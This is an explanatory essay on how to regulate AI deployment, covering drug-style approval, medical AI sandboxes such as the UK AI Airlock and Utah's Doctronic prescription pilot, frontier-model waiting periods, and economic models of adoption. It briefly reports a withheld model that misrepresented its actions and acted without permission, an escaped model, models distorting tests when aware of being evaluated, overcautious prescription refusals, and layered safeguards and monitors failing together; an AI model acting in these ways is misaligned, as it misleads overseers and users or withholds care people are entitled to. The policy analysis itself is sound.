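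OpenAI hopes to prevent irrecoverable errors with several layers of protection, including safety training, testing and monitoring. If four layers each stop 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, one action in 10,000 gets through, but if the same actions defeat every layer, one in ten gets through. Mowshowitz expects very capable models to be closer to the second case, because the skills that defeat one safeguard mostly defeat the others too. He would count the extra layers as at most one more chance to stop a dangerous action.

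Commentators disagree about how many AI harms could be of this kind. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a few decades at 10–20%, but acknowledges that this is a personal estimate, according to Financial Express' *'Same as pharma'*. Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares but thinks their claim is probably true. Jakub Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that their case depends on unresolved questions. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* objects that roughly the first two-thirds of Yudkowsky and Soares's book repeats a story its supporters developed mostly between 2005 and 2008, well before today's AI models.

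More evidence may not settle this soon. Nielsen points out that any route to catastrophe a person can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find. People who can think of such a route also have good reason not to publish it. He suspects that training also affects people's intuitions, and that physicists and chemists are more willing than economists to believe the physical world holds undiscovered dangers.

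The remaining question is who should bear the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy head, wrote on X that the company seemed, from its 2025 post, to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting, and otherwise to "just keep shipping". That standard and Thierer's demand for proof share a weakness, because the first clear evidence of a harm that people can't correct might be the disaster itself.

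### Lessons that go out of date

Critics also doubt that lessons from one system will carry over to the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

Mowshowitz thinks sudden changes have already happened. He lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, among the plausible examples. He expects more important ones, in which greater capability makes a safety method stop working just as it makes failures more dangerous. He argues that developers who wait for visible harm while capability grows exponentially will respond too late.

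Lawmakers have even less time to learn. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. He thinks political institutions move far more slowly. By the time a legislature has studied a failure, developers may have replaced the model that caused it.

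OpenAI replies that it expects progress to be gradual. It also looks for safety methods that improve as models do. For example, it has shown that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws, and it has used o1's reasoning to make the model follow its rules better. Mowshowitz agrees that a method of this sort works well now, but predicts disaster if developers rely on it for far more capable systems in unfamiliar situations.

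Gradual improvement on single steps can produce a sudden jump in the ability to finish long tasks. Consider a task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 12% of such tasks. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Someone defending against a 20-step cyberattack could therefore see a harmless system become dangerous while an engineer measuring single steps sees only gradual improvement. Lessons about the earlier system's typical mistakes might still apply to the new one, but the lesson that it can't finish an attack would not.

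People also disagree about what the record shows. Brundage, who was closely involved in the release of GPT-2 in 2019, denied that OpenAI first withheld the model because it expected powerful AI to arrive suddenly. He said the company released it in stages and shared what it learned at each one. Mowshowitz added that critics at the time wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model immediately. The feared misuse never came, but OpenAI could not have known that in advance, and a staged release let it check for misuse while it could still halt the release.

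More recently, OpenAI held back a model in September 2026. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that the model was more likely than earlier products to misrepresent its actions and sometimes acted without the user's permission. Years of learning from released models had not prevented this, which weakens the claim of continuity. But OpenAI's tests detected the behaviour before release, so some of the company's knowledge about finding such problems evidently still applied.

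### The comparison with drug approval

Critics often propose that AI developers should face the same test as drug companies. Hinton said in October 2026 that a company has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug, and that this was "the very least we should have for AI". In May, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested releasing models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order President Trump signed in June states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

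The philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared AI deployment to the release of a drug in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill in 2023. He imagined a drug company announcing the "gradual iterative deployment" of a medicine with known safety problems, and thought nobody would take it seriously. Drug companies first test a treatment on volunteers who have given informed consent, and studies continue in larger populations after approval.

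The comparison with drugs is strongest on trials. Drug trials are also a way of learning from use, but they begin with a few people who know the risks, and the seller has to produce the evidence. Both principles could be applied to AI. They also address the calculation about the first 30,000 uses, since a small trial can reveal a common failure before it affects millions of people.

The comparison with drug approval is weaker when it comes to what the regulator would be testing. A drug is a fixed compound, whereas an AI model behaves differently after further training, with different users, or when connected to other software, as Just Security points out. Cohen says doctors can largely describe in advance how the effects of aspirin or a statin vary between people, but not how a medical AI will perform in each hospital. Karnofsky adds that drug trials measure chosen indicators of health, while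 the possible harms of AI are broader and vaguer. Regulators usually approve medical devices for an intended use, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* therefore questions what "proven safe" would mean, and argues that requiring approval for tools that produce speech may be unconstitutional.

Drugs and AI models also differ in how long they take to develop and test. Drug trials take years, partly because companies design each phase using results from the last, and US regulators may take up to 30 days to review each phase before it starts. Training an advanced AI model usually takes several months, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). The analyst in Sky News Arabia says a model becomes outdated in about six months, so a review lasting years would approve only obsolete products. But an AI review need not last that long, because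 testers can put thousands of questions to a model in a day, whereas some side effects of a drug take years to appear.

Opponents also fear political abuse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Juan Londoño (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects an approval agency to favour large companies and punish those the government dislikes. Yet he thinks the informal system the United States had by July 2026 might be worse. The White House had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and the company shut them down for weeks, with no public standard for what would make them safe enough. Londoño concedes that FDA-style approval at least offers due process and some predictability.

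Approval before release is most workable where a regulator can define the danger and test for it. Just Security suggests cybersecurity, because a model either exploits a given software flaw or it doesn't. The June order directs US agencies to develop a classified test of such abilities, though review before release remains voluntary. Some medical uses would suit approval too. The Progressive cites a 2026 study in which a language model underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies in a structured test. A regulator could set a maximum error rate on such a test for any chatbot sold to give medical advice. Passing it would give very little evidence of how the same model would behave as a coding agent.

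## The case for supervised experimentation

Supervised experimentation exposes a few people to an AI product before many, as a drug trial does, but doesn't require formal approval for every product. Its advocates accept both Wildavsky's case for learning from use and the critics' point that later failures mostly add harm. They therefore want real use on a small scale, with somebody measuring the results and somebody able to stop it.

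### How the tools work

In a staged release, a developer publishes weaker versions of a system first and waits before publishing stronger ones. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Researchers used the intervals to study the smaller versions. With the last release, OpenAI reported that people in a Cornell University survey had found the full version's text somewhat more credible than the smaller versions' text. It also reported that its own detector caught about 95% of the full version's text and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but could not take back versions people had already downloaded.

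Developers can recall a model that people access through an interface, as with GPT-3. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off one customer or replace the model for everyone at once. But switching off a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it, and a company with paying customers has reasons to leave it on.

The organisers of a limited pilot can set a stopping rule before the first user arrives. They write down what they will count, how many failures will halt the trial, and who will decide. Otherwise people who have invested in the product may explain away each failure.

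Choosing how many serious errors should halt a pilot involves a trade-off. Suppose a pilot covers 1,000 patients, and the organisers can tolerate a serious error rate of 0.1% but not 0.5%. If they stop at the second serious error, they will halt an intolerable product 96% of the time, but also a tolerable one 26% of the time. Waiting for the third error reduces these false alarms to 8%, but allows about one in eight intolerable products to complete the pilot. A larger pilot could make both mistakes less common, but it would expose more patients.

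A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator watches a company test a product, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The company usually proposes a test and its safeguards, and the regulator then sets limits and asks for regular reports. The regulator also learns from the test and may change its rules as a result. Permits that let robotaxis expand city by city work similarly.

### The UK's AI Airlock

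The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. For its second phase, which ran from April 2025 to May 2026, the agency chose seven products from 51 applications, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Four went only through simulation, which the NHS describes as a structured workshop where experts discuss realistic cases. The other three also had tests on data. Even the "real-world" tests were not supposed to affect anyone's care.

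The most informative case was TORTUS, an AI scribe that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. Its language model can invent content, and an invented diagnosis would make the scribe closer to a diagnostic tool. The company tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run, in which software processes real data but nobody relies on its output.

One safeguard, the Shell, looks for invented content and removes it. It reduced the share of text chunks that strayed outside the product's purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in virtual tests and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The relative reduction was therefore smaller in real use (55%) than in virtual tests (86%), though MHRA calls the Shell consistently effective in both. The other safeguard blocks instructions that conflict with the product's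 purpose. It worked well against staged attacks but had no significant effect in real use, probably because real users rarely attacked the system.

Small error rates per chunk add up over a whole note. About 39% of real notes contained some out-of-scope content without active safeguards, and 20% did with them. These figures match the per-chunk rates of 2.9% and 1.3% if a typical note has about 17 chunks and each goes out of scope independently (1 − 0.971^17 ≈ 39% and 1 − 0.987^17 ≈ 20%). A developer who looked only at the 1.3% per-chunk rate could easily miss that one note in five contained out-of-scope content.

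The TORTUS case therefore supports the main claim for supervised experimentation. Real data revealed something the virtual tests had missed, without putting patients at risk. But a shadow run can't show how doctors behave once they rely on the notes. Workshop participants expected people to check a tool less carefully as it proved reliable, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch. They suggested tracking how long doctors spend reviewing a note and how much they edit it, which requires months of real use.

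MHRA learned more about managing updates from the other two products with data tests. NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. Its team designed a monitoring system that blocks a planned change if measures such as the rate of invented content miss a set threshold. The team also found that developers could not rely on a second language model as the only judge of quality. Panakeia compared two versions of its software for analysing slides of bowel tissue. The newer version performed better and had the same purpose and risk class, but current guidance did not make clear whether such an update counts as a significant change.

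The four simulation cases mostly produced better questions. Octopath's cancer software detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real, so pathologists' counts may be a poor standard for judging it. The software found about 91% of what it should have, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week. DeepX Health asked how to detect a skin-cancer tool that does well on average but badly on some skin tones. It also showed that removing a doctor's confirmation could change the risk even if the model stayed the same.

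Eye2Gene helps identify genetic eye diseases. These are so rare, and often so hard to confirm, that the tool's developers struggled to decide how large a drop in performance should trigger action. The problem with Numan's weight-loss assistant was that remembering symptoms, explaining blood results and giving personal advice might each seem low-risk, but together they can make a wellness app work like a medical device.

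The MHRA drew 31 recommendations from the phase. Several concern predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer and its assessor agree in advance which updates the manufacturer may make and what evidence each one needs. Draft regulations for 2026 would formally recognise these plans in UK law. They would not apply to general laboratory diagnostics such as Panakeia's, or to devices in the lowest risk class, which includes TORTUS under its maker's own certification. The reform would therefore not cover the product with the clearest evidence of unexpected behaviour.

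The research agency Woodnewton evaluated the programme independently, using interviews, observation and surveys. Participants liked how MHRA ran it and valued the open discussion. Some found the workshops too theoretical, or thought people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. Six months of engagement also put pressure on the teams, and technical experts wanted six to 12 months for testing. The most consistent request was for MHRA to turn the findings into clear guidance. The evaluation provides good evidence that participants found the Airlock useful, but little evidence about whether any patient is safer. MHRA's *AI Airlock* page announced a third phase in October 2026, with multi-year funding and longer tests.

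### Europe's sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other states. The supervising authority can suspend a test if it finds a significant risk that cannot be reduced. When the test ends, the authority writes a report that the participant can use as evidence of compliance. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for any damage they cause.

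A state could meet a deadline like this with an office and an application form, so the number of sandboxes is a poor measure of what anyone has learned from them. The common principles that member states agreed in December 2026 address learning more directly. They cover all kinds of products and call for clear entry conditions, rules on participants' liability, and procedures to suspend or end harmful experiments, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). They also include guidance on collecting and analysing results, which could matter a great deal for small pilots, because regulators can combine results from several countries only if everyone measured roughly the same things. However, the principles are a recommendation, so no state has to follow them.

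### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah goes further than the UK by waiving rules while patients use the product. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can give a company temporary relief from a state rule if the agency responsible for that rule agrees. Each agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, and the office can end it at any time, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's early partners included ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, whose product helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

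The best-known pilot is with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Patients answer clinical questions online and pay $4 for each renewal. The system launched with about 190 common drugs, excluding injectables and medicines for pain management or ADHD. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Doctronic had told regulators its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company reviewed those cases itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription, so the pilot still had much to establish about how well the AI handles renewals.

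The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot's three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. The AI may never start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

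Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, all from the first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. Neither doctor supported the other 3%, which were about 2% of all requests.

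The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks. The second doctor saw only cases the first had questioned, so a second review could raise but not lower the AI's score. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the sample was small. They also relied on the information the AI had collected, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not know they had reason to disagree. The state has begun an independent review, which will be most useful if the reviewers can also check patients' other medical records.

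The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions overcautious. Utah officials told the medical licensing board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that overcaution was good. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well help patients, but the company would need new evidence for the tuned version because the existing results come from the more cautious one.

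After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. An outside security test found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Because a doctor approves every renewal at this stage, the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the AI would be safe on its own.

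The pilot also exposed a weakness in its rules. Under the original terms, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each of the roughly 190 drugs, so a whole group of drugs could have advanced after only a handful of cases. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group before that group can advance. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would still be consistent with a serious error rate of up to 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. In May 2026, it studied whether to require access to a patient's existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

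In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which the board said it had learned of only after launch. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, but it later set up a joint working group with the board. The American College of Physicians argued that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors does not by itself establish that the AI can safely work alone. It pointed out that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. This is a strong criticism of the pilot's main measure, and tracking what happens to patients after renewal would address it better than more data on agreement.

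Some of Utah's later terms are stricter. For pilots in which an AI recommends new treatments, such as Nolla Health's for mild acne, two independent doctors must approve every prescription at first. A company can apply to move past this stage only after at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops across hundreds of cases. A severe adverse event sends the whole system back to full human review.

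### Help for firms and knowledge about safety

Sandboxes seem to help the companies that enter them. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that British financial start-ups that entered the financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not. Investors may see admission as a sign of quality or of lower legal risk. Doctronic gained a way to operate at all, since state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

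None of this is evidence about safety, since a sandbox could double its participants' funding and speed every product to market without anyone finding a fault. There is less evidence that sandboxes produce safety knowledge, and the best of it comes from TORTUS's real notes and Utah's early results. TORTUS could have run the same tests on its own, but the Airlock got the results to a regulator and then to everyone else, including competitors whose scribes may drift in the same way. Deployment alone often doesn't spread results this way. No study has compared similar products inside and outside a sandbox to see which group's faults people find and fix sooner.

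### Objections to sandboxes

Companies that volunteer for inspection are probably more careful than those that don't, and regulators choose among the volunteers. The MHRA accepted only one applicant in seven. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how often products fail across the market, but they can still reveal types of failure. If a company willing to publish its errors finds out-of-scope content in 39% of notes when its safeguards are off, other scribes without safeguards should be checked for the same problem.

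Small samples are a harder problem, because a pilot with 1,000 clean cases can't rule out a fatal error that occurs once in 10,000. Advocates can reply that monitoring should continue after the pilot, as the number of users grows. This works for rare errors that do limited harm, since each new stage improves the estimate, but not for irrecoverable ones.

Sandboxes may also favour established companies. In the Airlock's pilot phase, applicants paid no fee but had to fund their own studies, according to the MHRA. Utah requires participants to insure themselves or buy specialist cover before they enrol a patient. Small firms may not be able to afford these costs. Doctronic is a start-up, though, so the greater advantage may go to the first company admitted. An agreement with one named company leaves its competitors bound by the old rule. Utah reduces this advantage by publishing its agreements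 and admitting competitors. It has since signed prescription agreements with Legion Health and August AI.

Supporters and critics also disagree about who is liable when something goes wrong. The Center for Data Innovation thinks the Utah agreement helps by settling responsibility in advance, so pharmacists can take part without risking their licences. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, wrote that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injured patients. State officials have since reported changes to the terms to clarify liability, and they list Mello as a member of their healthcare advisory group. The state says patients keep all their usual rights to sue.

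The most serious objection is that sandboxes are deregulation under another name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the state's programme as a way to deploy AI "without unnecessary restrictions", and companies negotiate their safeguards with the office. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) approvingly calls the EU's proposal a quiet attempt at regulatory simplification. The Next Web's opinion article *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) argues that the federal drug regulator should set the rules for AI prescribing, and that a state sandbox can't be trusted to catch the risks.

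The SANDBOX Act, a US bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, makes this worry more concrete. As introduced, it would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. Cruz presented the bill as a way for developers to test new products without being held back by outdated rules. But as in Collingridge's dilemma, regulators would find it very hard to reimpose the old rule on a company that has spent ten years building a business around a waiver and has customers who depend on that business.

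A waiver works as an experiment if somebody measures the results, the relief ends on a fixed date, and a regulator can stop it early. Utah's prescription pilot meets these conditions on paper. Its agreement ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision. The office's incentives are a concern, because it exists partly to foster innovation and has about 40 more proposals to assess. Independent reviewers with access to the raw data would make the pilot's good results easier to believe.

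### Supervising the most advanced models

A hospital pilot limits harm by limiting the number of patients. Limiting users offers less protection against a very capable model, which might cause damage while only its developer is using it, as OpenAI's escaped model could have done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed laws that would extend supervision into the leading laboratories. Developers would have to assess risks and let outside evaluators work inside their companies to test models. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

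The waiting period resembles a staged release, except that it restricts what the developer itself does with the model. It would give evaluators time to find problems before those problems could affect a successor. Whether two or three months is enough depends on what the evaluators are looking for. They could run many tests in that time, but some failures appear only in long, unusual work, and the model's awareness of being tested could distort the results.

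David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, often by hindering competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei runs one of the companies the laws would cover, and Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor could not. But a rule covering only the most advanced models would spare most small firms, and a compulsory wait would especially hurt whichever company was ahead.

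Much would depend on who wrote the tests and chose the evaluators. If the leading laboratories did both, Sacks would have a strong case. A government with the power to block training could also use it against companies it disliked, which was Londoño's worry about an approval agency. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, and independent evaluators would make it harder for the laboratories to write rules that suited themselves.

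## Whether learning needs real use, and whether use can be undone

The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants developers to wait are useful only if evaluators learn something in that time. Waiting prevents harm if they can find a model's faults in a laboratory, but if the faults appear only when the public uses the model, it postpones both the benefits and the discovery of the faults. Two economic models lead to nearly opposite recommendations on how fast to adopt AI, largely because they rest on different assumptions about this point. The recommendations also depend on whether people can stop using a technology once they know it is harmful.

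### Learning that comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. Every sector using the technology then starts to suffer damage, and some can't switch back.

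Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. It changes over time according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

so every quiet year makes a disaster seem a little less likely. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05). After 20 quiet years μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

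The equation doesn't include the number of sectors using the technology. In the model, people learn equally fast if nobody adopts it, so early adoption has no value as an experiment. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mainly for simplicity, but they also think people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss. That loss is the chance that a disaster is about to arrive (μλ), times the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology, times the harm from being stuck. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the technology improves, so the sectors with the least to lose switch first and the more dangerous ones follow. If every sector switched at once, a disaster would leave far more of them stuck.

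When potential damage is large, society should eventually adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the trapped sectors lose more. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years matters less. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Solving the adoption rule with these numbers shows that the faster technology starts earlier, after about nine years instead of 18, but by year 30 it has reached only about 14% of sectors, compared with 29% for the slower one.

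These dates are illustrations, and they depend on debatable assumptions. One is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so at first there would be nothing to gain from switching even if it were perfectly safe. The result about growth also depends on damage increasing with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assumed a fixed amount of damage in an earlier draft, faster growth sped up adoption. Fixed damage might suit a chatbot that reveals a customer's address, since a more capable chatbot would do about the same harm, but it suits a model that can attack computer systems much less well.

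In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and the most dangerous sectors may even adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman propose closing those sectors to the technology until a set date and leaving the rest free to choose. They call this a regulatory sandbox, but it has little in common with the UK's AI Airlock, because nobody runs a trial in the closed sectors. The proposal requires regulators to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

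### Learning that comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces the assumption that knowledge arrives by itself. In his two-period model, a planner (an imaginary authority that decides for all of society) chooses x, the share of possible uses that adopt AI in the first period. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. The technology is harmful with probability μ, in which case it also does damage d, which is larger than b.

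If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone finds out in the first period is x, the same as the share adopted. When no harm appears, the planner lowers the estimated probability of harm from μ to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

A starting probability of 30% falls to about 18% if AI spreads to half of all possible uses without any sign of harm, and to zero if it spreads to all of them without one. For laboratory learning, Gans replaces x in the formula with the chance that a test finds the harm, which stays the same however many people use the technology.

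He then asks how the possibility of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with when the planner can't learn. An optimist here expects the benefit to exceed the average harm (b > μd), and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

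When people learn from use and can reverse it, adoption provides information that the planner can act on. Laboratory learning provides the same information without adoption, so it gives no extra reason to start early. When adoption can't be reversed, the chance to learn gives an optimist who would have adopted everything a reason to hold some uses back until more is known. It may also lead a pessimist who would have adopted nothing to accept a limited trial, as long as harm isn't too likely.

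Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head" when only real use can reveal harm. That description is fair when use can be undone, but too strong when it can't, because an optimist should then slow down.

### A worked example

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 5, the chance of harm is 30%, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Expected damage is 1.5 per period, more than the benefit, so a planner who couldn't learn would never adopt the technology and would get a payoff of zero.

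If adoption is reversible, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. The technology has a 70% chance of being safe, in which case the planner keeps it, and this adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63. The total is +0.13, so the experiment's expected benefit slightly exceeds its expected harm.

If adoption is irreversible, the expected loss of 0.5 occurs again in the second period, and full adoption is worth −0.5 − 0.45 = −0.95. Adopting less reduces the loss, but no level of adoption produces a gain when the chance of harm is 30%. If the chance were 22%, irreversible adoption in about 44% of possible uses would be worth about +0.06.

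Now suppose the planner waits one period for a free laboratory test that catches harm 80% of the time. There is a 24% chance that the test finds harm and the planner abandons the technology. Otherwise the planner adopts it, with a 6% chance overall that the test has missed harm. The value is 0.9 × (0.76 × 1 − 0.06 × 5), or about +0.41. Waiting beats reversible adoption whenever the test catches more than about 54% of harm, provided it is free and raises no false alarms.

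In general, full, reversible adoption is worthwhile when μ, the chance of harm, is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where δ is the weight on the second period. In this example the cutoff is about 32%. Gans's January 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the cutoff to 46%, but the plus sign follows from the draft's own expression for social value. At a 40% chance of harm, full adoption would lose 0.46, even though 40% is below the printed formula's cutoff. The draft's formula for the best level of partial adoption doesn't match that expression either, so the figures above come directly from the expression. The abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), keeps the general conclusion that learning from use favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

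A two-period model may understate the value of learning, because people could use a safe technology for decades. If the second period counted nine times as much as the first, the cutoff for reversible adoption would rise from 32% to 71%. This doesn't by itself favour release over testing, since a longer future also increases the value of a technology that passes a test.

### How reversible is reversible enough?

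Few real deployments are completely reversible or completely irreversible. Suppose that, with probability s, society couldn't withdraw the technology after finding it harmful. Failing to withdraw it would mean a net loss of 4 in the second period (damage of 5 minus the benefit of 1), so full adoption in the example is worth 0.13 − 1.08s. It stops being worthwhile once s is above 12%. Anyone using this argument for wide release therefore has to be fairly confident that people could withdraw the technology.

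Undoing use takes more than an off switch, and published weights don't have one. Customers may have reorganised their work around a model and lost the staff who used to do the job. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might find it impossible to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students. In Gans's model, withdrawal also prevents only further damage, so learning still requires accepting the first period's expected loss of 0.5.

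When the possible harm is very large, experiments of this kind are worthwhile only if that harm is very unlikely. If the damage in the example were 1,000 instead of 5, full adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 0.2%, even with a perfect off switch. The harm that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would leave no second period in which to use the switch, so it counts as irreversible even if the developer can ordinarily turn the model off.

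In both models, a sure loss of 1 is also as bad as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000. Many people would consider the second worse, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that attitudes to risk could change the results considerably.

### How much a small trial reveals

In Gans's model, a trial on 1% of possible uses has only a 1% chance of revealing harm. This assumption favours large experiments, but it seems wrong for many ordinary failures, since a tiny share of a popular chatbot's traffic is enough to reveal a one-in-10,000 failure.

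Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow small trials to be more informative. They set the chance of learning from n users at (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and α is below 1. If κ is one million, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of producing the information when α is 0.5 and a 63% chance when α is 0.1.

This greatly changes the worked example. Suppose a trial on 1% of possible uses would certainly reveal any harm. Its expected loss is 0.005 and the later benefit is still 0.63, so the trial is worth about +0.62. It would be worth +0.61 even if those early users could never stop. A less reliable trial of this size beats full, reversible adoption if it catches more than about 54% of harm, which is almost the same threshold as for the laboratory test. This is probably the best economic argument for supervised experimentation.

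The argument is weaker for harms that appear only when many people use a product for a long time. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks innocuous at first but has broader effects on behaviour once everyone uses it. He also thinks laboratory studies could overstate the harm of AI in schools, because they might pick up students' loss of motivation when AI makes assessment harder but miss new ways of learning that take years to develop. A pilot in three schools for one term would have much the same limits.

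Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should first decide whether to allow full release or only a test with a maximum number of users, then use the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. They prefer this to making developers pay for harm, because developers may honestly expect less harm than the regulator does. In their example, a developer under full liability who thinks the chance of harm is 10% expects to pay 0.5 in compensation and earn 1, so it releases the product, even though a regulator who thinks the chance is 30% expects damage of 1.5. To set a tax that corrected for the developer's optimism, the regulator would need to know what the developer really believed, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

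This result judges outcomes by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's 10% figure were correct, limiting users would only delay a good product. Still, a short trial gives both sides evidence about who is right, and it does much less harm than a wrong decision about full release.

Developers sometimes run such trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model while the company learned more about the risks. In their model, however, an unregulated developer exposes more people during the test than society would want, and later releases some products that do more harm than good.

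### Whether silence is good news

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, treat the absence of visible harm as evidence of safety, which is reasonable if people would notice the harm. If full adoption has only a probability q of revealing harm that exists, reversible adoption in the worked example is worth 1.08q − 0.95, which is positive only if q is above about 88%. Real monitoring may well fall short of this, since about half of the incidents in *Evaluation Blindness* set off no alert.

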